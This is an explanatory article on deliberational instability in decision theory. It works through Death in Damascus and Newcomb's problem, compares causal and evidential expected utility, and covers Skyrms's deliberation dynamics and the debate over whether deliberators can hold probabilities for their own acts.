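# Deliberational instability: when noticing what you are inclined to do changes what it is best to do

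## What is the problem of the man who met Death in Damascus?

Deliberational instability, which most of the literature calls decision instability, occurs when leaning towards any one act makes another look better. It is studied in decision theory, which asks how someone ought to choose, given what they believe and value. Usually, a person's beliefs about the world don't change while they think about a choice. Sometimes, though, the person's own inclination is evidence about the facts on which the choice depends, so each change of mind gives them new evidence. The standard example is an old tale about a man who tries to escape Death, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) turned into a decision problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

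### The story and the payoffs

In the tale, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells the man to expect him the next day. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door. The man protests that he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him there because he already knew they were to meet in Aleppo.

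W. Somerset Maugham used a version of the story in his play *Sheppey*, and John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra* takes its title from the play. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates other versions to the ninth century and probably earlier. In the Talmudic version, translated in Sefaria's *Angel of Death (primary)*, King Solomon sends two scribes to the district of Luz to save them, and they die when they arrive.

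Gibbard and Harper then add that the man knows how Death works, which the man in the tale did not. Death keeps an appointment book that lists a time and place for each person. He fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. A person dies if and only if he is in the listed city at the listed time. The man knows that the book already has an entry for him for tomorrow, but he doesn't know which city it lists. He would take his being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that it lists Damascus, and likewise for Aleppo.

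The original gives no figure for "highly reliable". Let Death be right nine times in ten, let life be worth 1 and death 0, and let nothing else matter to the man. (Some versions do let something else matter. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, charges the traveller a small cost for fleeing, which makes Damascus slightly the better place to be.) He has two options, and the payoffs are these:

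| | The entry is Damascus | The entry is Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 1 |
| **Go to Aleppo** | 1 | 0 |

### Acts, states and credences

The rows of the table are acts, the options open to the person deciding. The columns are states, facts that the person cannot influence but that, together with the act, determine the outcome. In this problem, the state is which city Death has written down.

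The words "cannot influence" matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed fact when studying makes it more likely. The man in Damascus could make the same mistake by heading his columns "Death has predicted correctly" and "Death has predicted wrongly". Both rows would then read 0 and 1, so the cities would look exactly alike, and he might decide that there was nothing to think about. But whether the prediction comes true is partly up to him. He cannot change the entry, but if it is Aleppo, he can falsify it by staying at home.

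The man does not know the state, so he has to work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. If his credence that the entry is Damascus is 0.6, his credence that it is Aleppo is 0.4. He may also have credences about what he himself will do. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. This is called an act probability, and in the models in this field it represents how strongly he is inclined to go there.

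One more notion is necessary, that of conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. The probability of a state K given an act A is

P(K | A) = P(K and A) / P(A),

provided that P(A) is not zero. Suppose the man gives 0.5 to going to Aleppo, and 0.45 to going there when the entry is in fact Aleppo. Then his probability that the entry is Aleppo, given that he goes, is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9.

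Death's reliability consists of two conditional probabilities of this kind: 0.9 that the entry is Aleppo given that the man goes there, and 0.9 that it is Damascus given that he stays. Being right nine times in ten overall would not be enough. If nine people in ten always stayed in Damascus, Death could achieve that by writing "Damascus" for everyone, and anyone who rode to Aleppo would be safe. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) imposes the same condition on the predictor in a related puzzle. It adds that, once the act is given, nothing the chooser knows about himself may make him think the prediction more or less accurate in his own case. The man in Damascus therefore has no private reason to think he is an exception.

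### Causes, signs and two kinds of expected utility

Going to Aleppo is strong evidence that Death will be there, but it doesn't cause him to be there, because the entry is weeks old. Much more ordinary events can also be evidence for something they don't cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

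The difference matters when one tries to say how good an act is. Its expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, weighting states by their present, unconditional probabilities:

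U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

Evidential decision theory also tells people to maximise expected utility, but it weights the states by their probabilities given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K).

In both formulas, u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when the state is K, and Σ means adding up the products for all the states.

The letters come from Gibbard and Harper, who used V for an act's value as news and U for its effectiveness in getting what one wants. Their own version of U used credences in conditionals, such as "if I were to go to Aleppo, the entry would be Aleppo". Since the journey cannot affect the entry, the man's credence in that conditional is just his credence that the entry is Aleppo, and the result is the same as the formula above. That formula takes the form David Lewis gave it in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988). Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational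 Choice*, recalls that the joint paper grew out of a conference in the spring of 1975, when Gibbard was staying at his house and the two talked late about a result of Lewis's on conditionals and probability.

Take a moment at which the man's credence is 0.6 that the entry is Damascus. The causal formula gives

U(go to Aleppo) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

U(stay in Damascus) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4,

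so he should go. More generally, U favours whichever city he now thinks less likely to be in the book. The evidential formula makes no use of the 0.6. It puts the chance of survival at 0.1 in either city and declares a tie.

### Newcomb's problem

Theorists separated the two formulas because of an earlier case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

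Neal calculates that with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, V is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. U favours taking both. If x is the person's credence that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000x dollars and two boxes are worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever x is. The two formulas give different answers whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Nozick presumed that at 60 per cent everyone would take both boxes, but Neal thinks he was mistaken.

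Those who favour one box point out that people who take one box mostly leave with a million and people who take two mostly do not. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that the million is either there or not by the time anyone chooses. Lewis accused the evidential theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news" because it recommends acts that would be good news about things the person cannot control. The accusation is most persuasive in a medical version of the problem, which Harper works through. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it does not cause cancer, but that some underlying condition tends to produce both the habit and the disease. Abstaining would be a good sign about her health but would not protect it. Yet if the correlation is strong enough, abstaining has the higher V, so the evidential theory recommends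 it.

Many people who find that verdict absurd still want to take one box. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards one, and roughly another 31 per cent gave some other answer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, says decision theorists have reached no consensus on either Newcomb's problem or Death in Damascus.

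A causal decision theorist, however, deliberates very differently about the two problems. Someone who notices a leaning towards both boxes will become surer that the opaque box is empty, which is bad news but no reason to switch, because taking both boxes is better than taking one even when the opaque box is empty. Armendt remarks that deliberation in such a case may simply continue until one is highly confident of taking both. The man in Damascus has no act that is better in every state, so what he should do according to U depends entirely on his credences about the book.

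### How the man's conclusions undermine themselves

Suppose the man reasons causally and begins by assuming he will be at home tomorrow, as he is on most days. A reliable predictor would have foreseen this, so he thinks that the entry is probably Damascus and that Aleppo is safer. He decides to buy the camel.

Now he notices that he has decided to flee to Aleppo. Death usually predicts such decisions correctly, so Death has probably written "Aleppo". If so, the danger is in Aleppo and he would do better to stay in Damascus, so he puts his money away.

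But he can also notice that he is now inclined to stay. If he does stay, Death has probably foreseen it, including his second thoughts, so the entry in Death's appointment book is probably Damascus. That makes Aleppo safer, and he is again inclined to go there.

At each turn the man correctly follows causal decision theory by preferring the city that his credences at that moment make safer. He takes his changes of mind to alter only his evidence about the book, not the book itself. His reason for going to Aleppo was that Death would probably be in Damascus, which he believed only because he expected to stay there. Once he concludes that he should go, he no longer expects to stay, so he loses his reason for going. The argument for staying fails in the same way, because it depends on his expecting to leave. Harper describes this pattern using act probabilities: staying has the higher U when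 the man's probability of going to Aleppo is above one half, and going has the higher U when that probability is below one half.

He also cannot outwit Death by going through the cycle of reasoning once more than Death expects, because Death predicts where he will be, however he arrives at the decision. And if he tries to act on his first conclusion and ignore the rest of his reasoning, he has to disregard his current belief that he is on his way to Aleppo. Armendt argues that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs one has when making it.

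The man might swing between the cities until morning, or he might be moved less each time until he comes to rest. Which of these happens depends on how strongly he leans at each turn and how far each leaning should shift his credence about the book, and a purely verbal description of the circle leaves out both. One question, then, is where this reasoning leads. The other is what he should do: whether he has better reason to ride or to stay, and whether the place where his deliberation ends, if it ends, has any authority over the choice.

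## How does noticing an inclination change what it is best to do?

Death's reliability determines how far each change of inclination should move the man's credence about the book. He will go to Aleppo with probability p and stay in Damascus with probability 1 − p. The probability that the entry is Aleppo is 0.9 if he goes and 0.1 if he stays. Overall, then,

P(entry is Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

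He survives in Aleppo only if the entry is Damascus, and in Damascus only if the entry is Aleppo, so

U(go to Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p,

U(stay in Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

U(go) − U(stay) = 0.8 − 1.6p.

| p | P(entry is Aleppo) | U(go) | U(stay) | U(go) − U(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 |

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, derives the same pattern for an almost perfect predictor. If life is worth 1, the expected utility of going to a city is then one minus the probability of going there.

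The evidential value V stays at 0.1 for both cities whatever p is, and U(go) falls to 0.1 when p reaches 1. The two values match there because, as Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, an act's evidential value is its causal expected utility on the supposition that one does it.

### A small cost of travelling

The two acts tie at p = 0.5 because the story is symmetric. Suppose instead that the journey lowers the man's utility by 0.1, whether or not he survives it. Then U(go) is 0.8 − 0.8p and U(stay) is still 0.1 + 0.8p, so U(go) − U(stay) is 0.7 − 1.6p and the acts tie at p = 0.4375. Going is now better only if he leans somewhat towards staying.

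At that point, his credence that the entry is Aleppo is 0.45. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) describes a game show that yields the same figure. A contestant may open one of two boxes, and a reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box he predicted the contestant would not open. Opening box A also earns a bonus of $10. The boxes are equally attractive when the contestant's credence that the money is in A is 0.45. The two credences match because the bonus is a tenth of the prize, just as the cost of the journey is a tenth of the value of the man's life.

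That credence about the state depends only on the payoffs, but the act probability that produces it also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If Death were never wrong, the man would reach a credence of 0.45 at p = 0.45 instead of p = 0.4375.

### The rate at which the ranking changes

The same calculation works for any two acts, A and B, and any two states, K1 and K2. Let p now be the probability of A. Let d1 be A's advantage over B in K1, which is u(A, K1) − u(B, K1), and let d2 be its advantage in K2. Then

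U(A) − U(B) = P(K1) d1 + P(K2) d2 = d2 + P(K1)(d1 − d2),

P(K1) = P(K1 | B) + p [P(K1 | A) − P(K1 | B)].

Only P(K1) varies with p. Putting its formula into the line above it shows that the gap between the acts changes with p at the constant rate

[P(K1 | A) − P(K1 | B)] × (d1 − d2).

The expression in square brackets measures how strongly the choice of act is evidence about the state. The difference d1 − d2 measures how much the state matters to which act is better. If either is zero, a change of inclination does not change the gap.

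For the man in Damascus, let A be going and K1 the state in which the entry is Aleppo. The evidence term is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Going has an advantage of −1 if the entry is Aleppo and 1 if it is Damascus, so d1 − d2 is −2 and the rate is −1.6. If the journey makes going worse by 0.1, both advantages fall by 0.1 and their difference stays the same, which moves the point where the options tie without changing the rate.

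If the rate is negative, leaning towards either act makes it look worse compared with the other, so the choice is self-frustrating. A positive rate has the opposite effect and makes the choice self-reinforcing. Both terms come from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. They use "decision dependence" for the idea that what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do.

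Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* uses a stricter definition, on which a choice is self-frustrating only if the person knows that, whichever act they choose, the other would turn out better. The difference matters because a negative rate does not by itself produce instability. Suppose the journey costs 0.1 and Death is right only 53 per cent of the time. The rate is −0.12, but going is worth 0.43 and staying 0.47 even when the man is certain that he will stay. Going falls further behind as p rises, so staying is always better and he has no reason to change his mind. With this travel cost, Death has to be right more than 55 per cent of the time before the man's inclination can change which act is better.

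A choice can also be self-frustrating without a predictor. In one of Gallow's examples, a time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, and the traveller can stop only one general. According to history books, the library burned, and the example assumes that the past cannot be changed. So if the traveller stops the general on the left, the one on the right must have had the orders, and vice versa. Let A be stopping the left general and K1 the state in which he has the orders. If a saved library is worth 1, the evidence term is −1 and d1 − d2 is 2, so the rate is −2. The evidence term and d1 − d2 have the opposite signs in Damascus, where the act is evidence for the state that makes it bad rather than against the state that would make it good.

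Fusco gives a self-reinforcing example set in New Jersey. A very good predictor has left $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that a Hoboken resident would go there, and $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that the resident would stay. If she is never wrong, going to Secaucus is worth 15p dollars and staying is worth 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of going. The value of going relative to staying rises at a rate of $25 per unit of p, and the two acts tie at p = 0.4. Someone who starts at p = 0.25, perhaps after years of collecting money in Hoboken, values going at $3.75 and staying at $7.50. Leaning further towards staying then makes staying look even better, although the larger prize is in Secaucus.

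In Newcomb's problem, the rate is zero because d1 and d2 are both $1,000. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, a person who goes from being certain they will take one box to being certain they will take both still lowers their probability that the million is there from 0.9 to 0.1. The expected utility of taking both boxes drops from $901,000 to $101,000, and that of taking one from $900,000 to $100,000. Since the difference stays at $1,000, Plommer concludes that such feedback is not relevant to the decision.

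### Jeffrey conditionalization

The equation P(entry is Aleppo) = 0.1 + 0.8p holds at any one moment by the rules of probability. Using it to track how the man's probabilities change from one moment to the next requires a further assumption about how he learns.

The usual rule for learning is conditionalization. On becoming certain of something, one replaces each of one's old probabilities with the old probability given that thing. The man could use it on arriving in Aleppo, when he would raise his credence that the entry is Aleppo to 0.9. During his deliberation, however, he hasn't become certain of anything. He has only come to think it more likely that he will go. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who also developed evidential decision theory, proposed a rule for changes of this kind. Applied to the man, Jeffrey conditionalization is

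P_new(K) = P_new(go) P(K | go) + P_new(stay) P(K | stay).

The rule uses the new act probabilities but keeps the old probabilities of the state given each act. If p rises from 0.375 to 0.6, his credence that the entry is Aleppo rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and staying becomes better than going. If p rises to 1, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditionalization.

The rule assumes that P(K | go) and P(K | stay) remain fixed while p changes. This is reasonable if whatever the man learns by deliberating is evidence about what is written in the book only because it is evidence about where he will be. Fusco builds this assumption into the description of the predictor, so that becoming more confident of one act gives the person no reason to doubt that the prediction was right.

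Still, people can learn more from deliberation than which way they are leaning. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that if they also learn about their own beliefs and desires, the probabilities of the states given the acts may change. Suppose the man discovers that he is a ditherer, and believes that Death is right about ditherers only six times in ten. The conditional probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the rate changes from −1.6 to −0.4. This can't happen in the original story, because the man has no private reason to think he is an exception. Skyrms treats fixed conditional probabilities as a special case and also considers deliberation in which they change continuously.

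Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, found a case in which the assumption fails. Two players deliberate at the same time, and each works out what the other is likely to do by reproducing the other's calculations. For a player's changing beliefs over two successive rounds to fit Jeffrey's rule with fixed conditional probabilities, one of those probabilities would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Each player is learning from the other's reasoning as well as from changes in their own inclinations. The man in Damascus has no such second source of information, because Death filled in the book weeks ago.

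### Skyrms's model of deliberation

These rules connect the man's credence about the book to p, but they do not explain why p should change. The standard explanation is a model from Brian Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, which represents a person's indecision by their act probabilities. In each round of deliberation, the person calculates the expected utility of each act from their current credences, then revises the act probabilities in light of the results. Jeffrey conditionalization can then update their credences about the states, and the next round starts from the new credences.

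To revise the act probabilities, the person compares each act with the status quo. This is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the present act probabilities:

U(status quo) = Σ P(A) U(A).

For the man, the average value of going and staying, weighted by their probabilities p and 1 − p, is p(0.9 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.1 + 0.8p), or 0.1 + 1.6p − 1.6p². At p = 0.1, this average is 0.244. Going is well above it at 0.82, and staying is below it at 0.18.

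The status quo is what he could expect if he left the choice to a chance device that gave Aleppo a probability of p and whose result Death could not foresee. It is not a forecast of whether he will survive. At p = 0.5 the status quo is 0.5, although he believes that Death will find him nine times in ten. The two differ because U weights the states by their unconditional probabilities, and so leaves out the correlation between where he goes and what the book contains.

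According to Harper, a rule for revising act probabilities seeks the good if it raises the probability only of acts with a higher utility than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. When there are only two acts, neither is certain, and their utilities differ, the utility of the status quo lies between theirs, so seeking the good means raising the probability of the better act.

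The conditions settle the direction of the change but not its size. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, presents one of Skyrms's rules, which borrows a construction from the game theorist John Nash. Let c(A) be the amount by which A's utility exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not exceed it. The new probability of A is

P_new(A) = [k P(A) + c(A)] / [k + Σ c],

where Σ c adds up these amounts for all the acts. The number k is an "index of caution": the higher it is, the more slowly the person moves.

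When the man's probability of going is p = 0.1, c is 0.82 − 0.244 = 0.576 for going and zero for staying. With k = 1, his probability of going rises to 0.676 / 1.576, or about 0.43. With k = 10, it rises only to about 0.15.

If he is the bolder deliberator, Jeffrey's rule raises his credence that the entry is Aleppo from 0.18 to about 0.44. Going is now worth 0.56 and staying 0.44, so a single round has reduced Aleppo's lead from 0.64 to about 0.11. Whether his inclination settles or keeps moving back and forth in further rounds depends on the rule he follows and the size of its steps.

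### Why act probabilities should follow the utilities

Sometimes an agent learns nothing about the states by calculating utilities. If Death had filled in the book by tossing a coin, the man could learn nothing about the entry from his inclination. His first calculation would then be final, and he could choose the better act, or either one if they tied.

A rule designed for gradual deliberation can handle such cases badly. Harper describes a game in which a player has nothing more to learn after the first round, and one option is worth 1 to that player and the other 0.5. Another of Skyrms's rules multiplies an act's probability by the ratio of its utility to that of the status quo. Starting from 0.5, the probability of the better option rises to 0.667, then 0.8, then 0.889. After eight rounds, it is above 0.99 but still below 1. Skyrms justified further rounds by the information they might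 provide. Harper objects that these rounds provide none, so the model needs some shortcut that lets the player choose the better option at once.

If noticing his inclination may tell the man something new, he has a reason not to treat his first calculation as final. In Pacuit's summary of Skyrms's argument, a person who gives any positive probability to feedback leading to a different decision must keep deliberating or be incoherent. The argument ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. It explains why the man should not move straight to p = 1 when Aleppo looks better, but not why he should raise p at all.

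James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, argues that the man should revise p because he regards his choice as free. The man thinks that where he goes is up to him and that he will act on his own judgement of what is best, so finding that Aleppo looks better is evidence that he will go there. He would be ignoring that evidence if he left p unchanged. The evidence is not conclusive, because his judgement may change before he acts. Huttegger similarly argues that moving towards the act that now looks best is plausible when a person takes the present utilities as the best estimate of the final ones.

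The reason would not apply to someone who expected to be carried to Aleppo by force, or who knew from experience that he never did what he thought best. For such a person, judging that Damascus was safer might be no evidence that he would stay. Armendt assumes, for simplicity, that only the person's evaluations change their beliefs about what they will do. The model also requires that the man can assign a probability to going to Aleppo while still deciding whether to go, which some philosophers deny.

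## Can you hold a probability for an act you are still choosing?

The man's circle of reasoning depends on p, his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think nobody should use such a credence while still choosing. In Levi's slogan, deliberation crowds out prediction. A friend who sees the man looking at camels may assign a probability of 0.7 to his leaving, and the man could have done the same a week earlier, but on this view he should not assign it any probability while the choice is open.

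*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of the view. The weak thesis is that people do not assign probability 0 or 1 to the options they are choosing between. The strong thesis is that they assign those options no probabilities at all. The loop is compatible with the weak thesis, since p can stay between 0 and 1 until the man decides, but under the strong thesis there is no p.

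### Do act probabilities have any use?

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that act probabilities play no part in choosing. In his account, people consider what they expect to result from each act and how much they would like those results, then choose the act they like best, however probable it was. Nobody could work out the act probabilities from a person's choices or preferences, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing them. He takes a remark like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter" to mean that the speaker is unlikely to face a situation in which wearing shorts would be best. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to wear them.

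The man's U depends on p through his credence that the entry is Aleppo, which is 0.1 + 0.8p, even though p does not appear in the formula for U or V. More generally, Joyce (2009) argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that information about what one is likely to do is relevant when it changes one's view of what the acts are likely to cause, though it is irrelevant in Newcomb's problem.

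Spohn's principle has a drastic consequence here. If an event is more probable given one act than given another, anyone who has a probability for the event can work backwards to a probability for the act. For the man,

p = [P(entry is Aleppo) − 0.1] / (0.9 − 0.1).

If the man's credence that the entry is Aleppo is 0.58, p must be 0.6. Spohn therefore rules out unconditional probabilities for such events too, which means the man can have no credence about what Death wrote weeks ago, although other people can. Causal decision theorists need that credence to calculate U, so if they agree that p is useless, they must give up their theory in this case.

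Rabinowicz also asks why the credence should disappear if it does no harm. Suppose that last week the man had good evidence for assigning a probability of 0.05 to his leaving. He learns nothing that undermines this evidence when he starts to deliberate. The credence might even be useful, because he can spend less time on an unattractive option that he is unlikely to choose. Rabinowicz's other example of a use is that changing act probabilities would explain the loop that makes deliberation in Damascus unstable.

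Spohn replied privately that this treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that task. His reply counts against models of how p changes from one round to the next, but it does not show that the man lacks a credence about where he will go.

### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's other argument starts from the usual way of measuring credences. If someone thinks $90 is the fair price for a bet that returns $200 if an event happens, their betting rate for the event is 90/200, so their credence is 0.45. This method fails for a person's own acts, because a bet on an act is a reason to perform it.

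Suppose that p is 0.9, so that staying is worth 0.82 and going 0.18, and that the man's credences about the book stay fixed. Someone offers him a bet with a stake of 0.7 units of utility that returns 1.4 if he goes to Aleppo. If he takes the bet and goes, he gains 0.7, which raises the value of going to 0.88. That is better than staying, so he should accept. If both amounts are divided by ten, the odds are the same but the gain is only 0.07, so staying is still better and he should refuse. His willingness to bet depends on whether the gain is large enough to change his choice, so we can't infer his credence of 0.9 from it.

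Rabinowicz objects that this assumes the man is certain to go if he takes the bet. Betting on an act is different from deciding to perform it, and if the man doubts that he will go, he may refuse even the larger bet. To rule out such doubts, he would have to be certain that he will do whatever is best. If he can also work out what is best, he is certain which act he will perform, and that contradicts the weak thesis.

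A second version of the argument does not require certainty. If the man merely thinks he would probably go after taking the larger bet, and that he would probably take it, the offer raises his probability of going. But a betting rate is supposed to measure a credence that he has whether or not anyone offers him a bet. Rabinowicz notes that this reasoning also counts against credences about future acts, which Levi allows. One could protect those by imagining that the person forgets the bet as soon as they accept it, so that it gives them no motive later, but a present choice leaves them no time to forget.

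Rabinowicz therefore concedes that people have no ordinary betting rates for the acts they are choosing between. He concludes that someone can have a credence about an act without having a betting rate for it. Joyce argued similarly in 2002 that the difficulty of measuring such credences does not make them incoherent.

Rabinowicz also describes an unusual bet that could measure these probabilities. The man agrees to a price and a stake without knowing whether he will have to buy the bet or sell it, and has no idea which is more likely. The agreement then gives him no motive to go or to stay. Suppose his credence p is 0.6 and the stake is 0.1. At a price of 0.05, buying is worth 0.01 and selling −0.01. At 0.06, both are worth zero. If he judges the agreement by the worse of the two, he will accept it only at 0.06, which reveals his credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty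 is rare, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, would not give this result.

### Levi's argument from the rules of choice

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses bets to argue that assigning probabilities to the acts one is choosing between would make the rules of rational choice vacuous. Suppose someone strictly prefers option a to option b and can bet on choosing a. Since they can both take the bet and choose a, they lose nothing by paying any price up to the full stake, so their betting rate for a is 1. If betting rates are credences, this person is certain that they will choose a.

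Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain they will not perform it. So b and every other act worse than the best one are no longer options. Rules of choice are supposed to separate acceptable options from the rest, but now every remaining option is acceptable. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to their options.

Rabinowicz answers that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, someone who has any doubt about choosing an act should not pay the full stake for a bet on choosing it. Levi replies that the person is choosing the bet and the act as a single option, which rules out such doubt. Someone who considered the bet on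 its own would be predicting what they will do rather than deliberating.

Levi's reply rescues the betting argument, but he also says that the argument applies only if credences equal betting rates, which Rabinowicz denies. He does not claim that act credences are impossible or incoherent, only that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because a deliberating person could not use them to calculate expected values. Levi's argument, like Spohn's first, therefore depends on whether the credences are useful. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the arguments from betting and from empty rules of choice, and suggests many theoretical roles for such credences.

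### Evidential autonomy

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes Joyce's replies to Levi at length. Joyce first concedes that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". But one can avoid the fallacy by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. The man's reason for staying is that Death is probably in Aleppo, and the fact that he is likely to go there himself is only his evidence that Death is there.

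Joyce thinks much of the resistance to act probabilities comes from a different worry. Someone who changes their mind goes from being confident that they will stay to being confident that they will go, apparently without learning anything. Their new belief seems to follow their wishes, when it should follow the evidence. Drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own present decisions are self-fulfilling. If the person becomes sure that they are deciding to go, and their decision will cause them to go, their new confidence is itself good evidence that they will go.

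In 2007 Joyce called the principle that a rational person may ignore, while deliberating, any evidence about what they are likely to do "evidential autonomy". The principle applies only to acts that the person is now considering and thinks depend entirely on their decision, so someone who resolves tonight to stop smoking cannot use it to dismiss the evidence that they will give in tomorrow.

The principle allows the man to disregard the many nights he has spent in Damascus when he forms his credence about where he will be. Because it covers only evidence about his act, it does not allow him to disregard what that credence implies about the book. The loop depends on that implication.

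Joyce also endorses, as "basically right", Huw Price's stronger claim that people treat their free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Taken literally, this would stop the loop. The entry is not an effect of the journey, so its probability would be the same whether the man went or stayed. But he would then have to give up his belief that Death can predict his choice.

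Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They start from Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which defines a person's credences by their choices among gambles. Since a person's present choices reveal their credences, the theory does not allow credences about those choices. Joyce treats a growing intention to act as partly a belief that one will act, while Ramsey treats intentions as separate from beliefs and allows the belief only once the intention has formed. On both accounts, people who are deliberating learn what they will do by making up their minds, not by studying evidence about themselves.

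Liu and Price add that even Ramsey could allow act credences in deliberation with several steps. The man could lean towards Aleppo in one step, notice this, and form a credence that he will go. He could then use this credence as evidence about the book in the next step, which is all the loop requires.

### How much can the man know about himself?

Even if the man can have a credence about his own act, some credences may conflict with what else he knows about himself. He might know, for example, that he will end up choosing whatever has the highest U. A theorem that Skyrms calls the ratifiability lemma shows how much follows from this.

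Suppose a person is about to receive one of a finite number of pieces of information, update on it, and choose an act with the highest U. They know this, and they know which act they would choose in each case, including how they would break ties. According to the lemma, they already know that they will choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still has the highest U on the supposition that they choose it.

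To see why, suppose that either of two pieces of information, e1 and e2, would lead the person to choose A, and that nothing else would. Learning that they will choose A is then equivalent to learning that they will receive e1 or e2. The expected utility of A given this is a weighted average,

U(A | e1 or e2) = w U(A | e1) + (1 − w) U(A | e2),

where w is the probability of e1 given that they receive one of the two. The same weights apply to every other act. Since no other act is better than A given e1 or given e2, none is better on average. So A has the highest U on the supposition that they choose it. Acts that are not ratifiable must have probability zero. The information need not come from an experiment, since Skyrms's proof also covers someone who just sits and thinks.

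In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so a person with this much self-knowledge must be certain from the start that they will take both. Skyrms's case of the Mean Demon is worse. A demon who never errs predicts which of two acts a person will choose, and brings about State 1 if he predicts Act 1 and State 2 if he predicts Act 2. The payoffs are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
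|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | −50 | 0 |
| **Act 2** | 0 | −100 |

If the person is certain of choosing Act 1, they are certain of State 1, in which Act 2 would save them 50. If they are certain of choosing Act 2, they are certain of State 2, in which Act 1 would save them 100. Neither act is ratifiable, so by the lemma each has probability zero. But the person must choose one, so the probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who knows that they will maximise expected utility, and how they will break ties, therefore has no consistent credences in this case.

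Now suppose that they do not know how they will break ties. Let x be their probability for State 1. Then

U(Act 1) = −50x,

U(Act 2) = −100(1 − x),

and the acts tie at x = 2/3. If the person's information left x above 2/3, Act 2 would be better. They would be certain of choosing it, and so certain of State 2, which would make x zero. If x were below 2/3, they would be certain of choosing Act 1, which would make x equal to 1. Both results are contradictory, so x must be 2/3 whatever they learn. It must also be 2/3 beforehand, because a coherent person's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have later.

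The only consistent probabilities for the two states are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. Each act then has an expected utility of about −33.3, so a person who knows they will maximise expected utility knows only that they will do one act or the other. But if the person will maximise and does not know it, any value of x is consistent.

The same reasoning applies to the man in Damascus. If he learned something that made Aleppo the better choice, he would be certain of going there. His credence that the entry is Aleppo would then be 0.9, which would make Damascus better. If he knows that he will maximise U but not how he will break a tie, p must be 0.5. A man who starts deliberating at p = 0.1 therefore cannot know that he will end up maximising U. Skyrms calls a deliberator "myopic" if he does not think ahead to the moment of choice.

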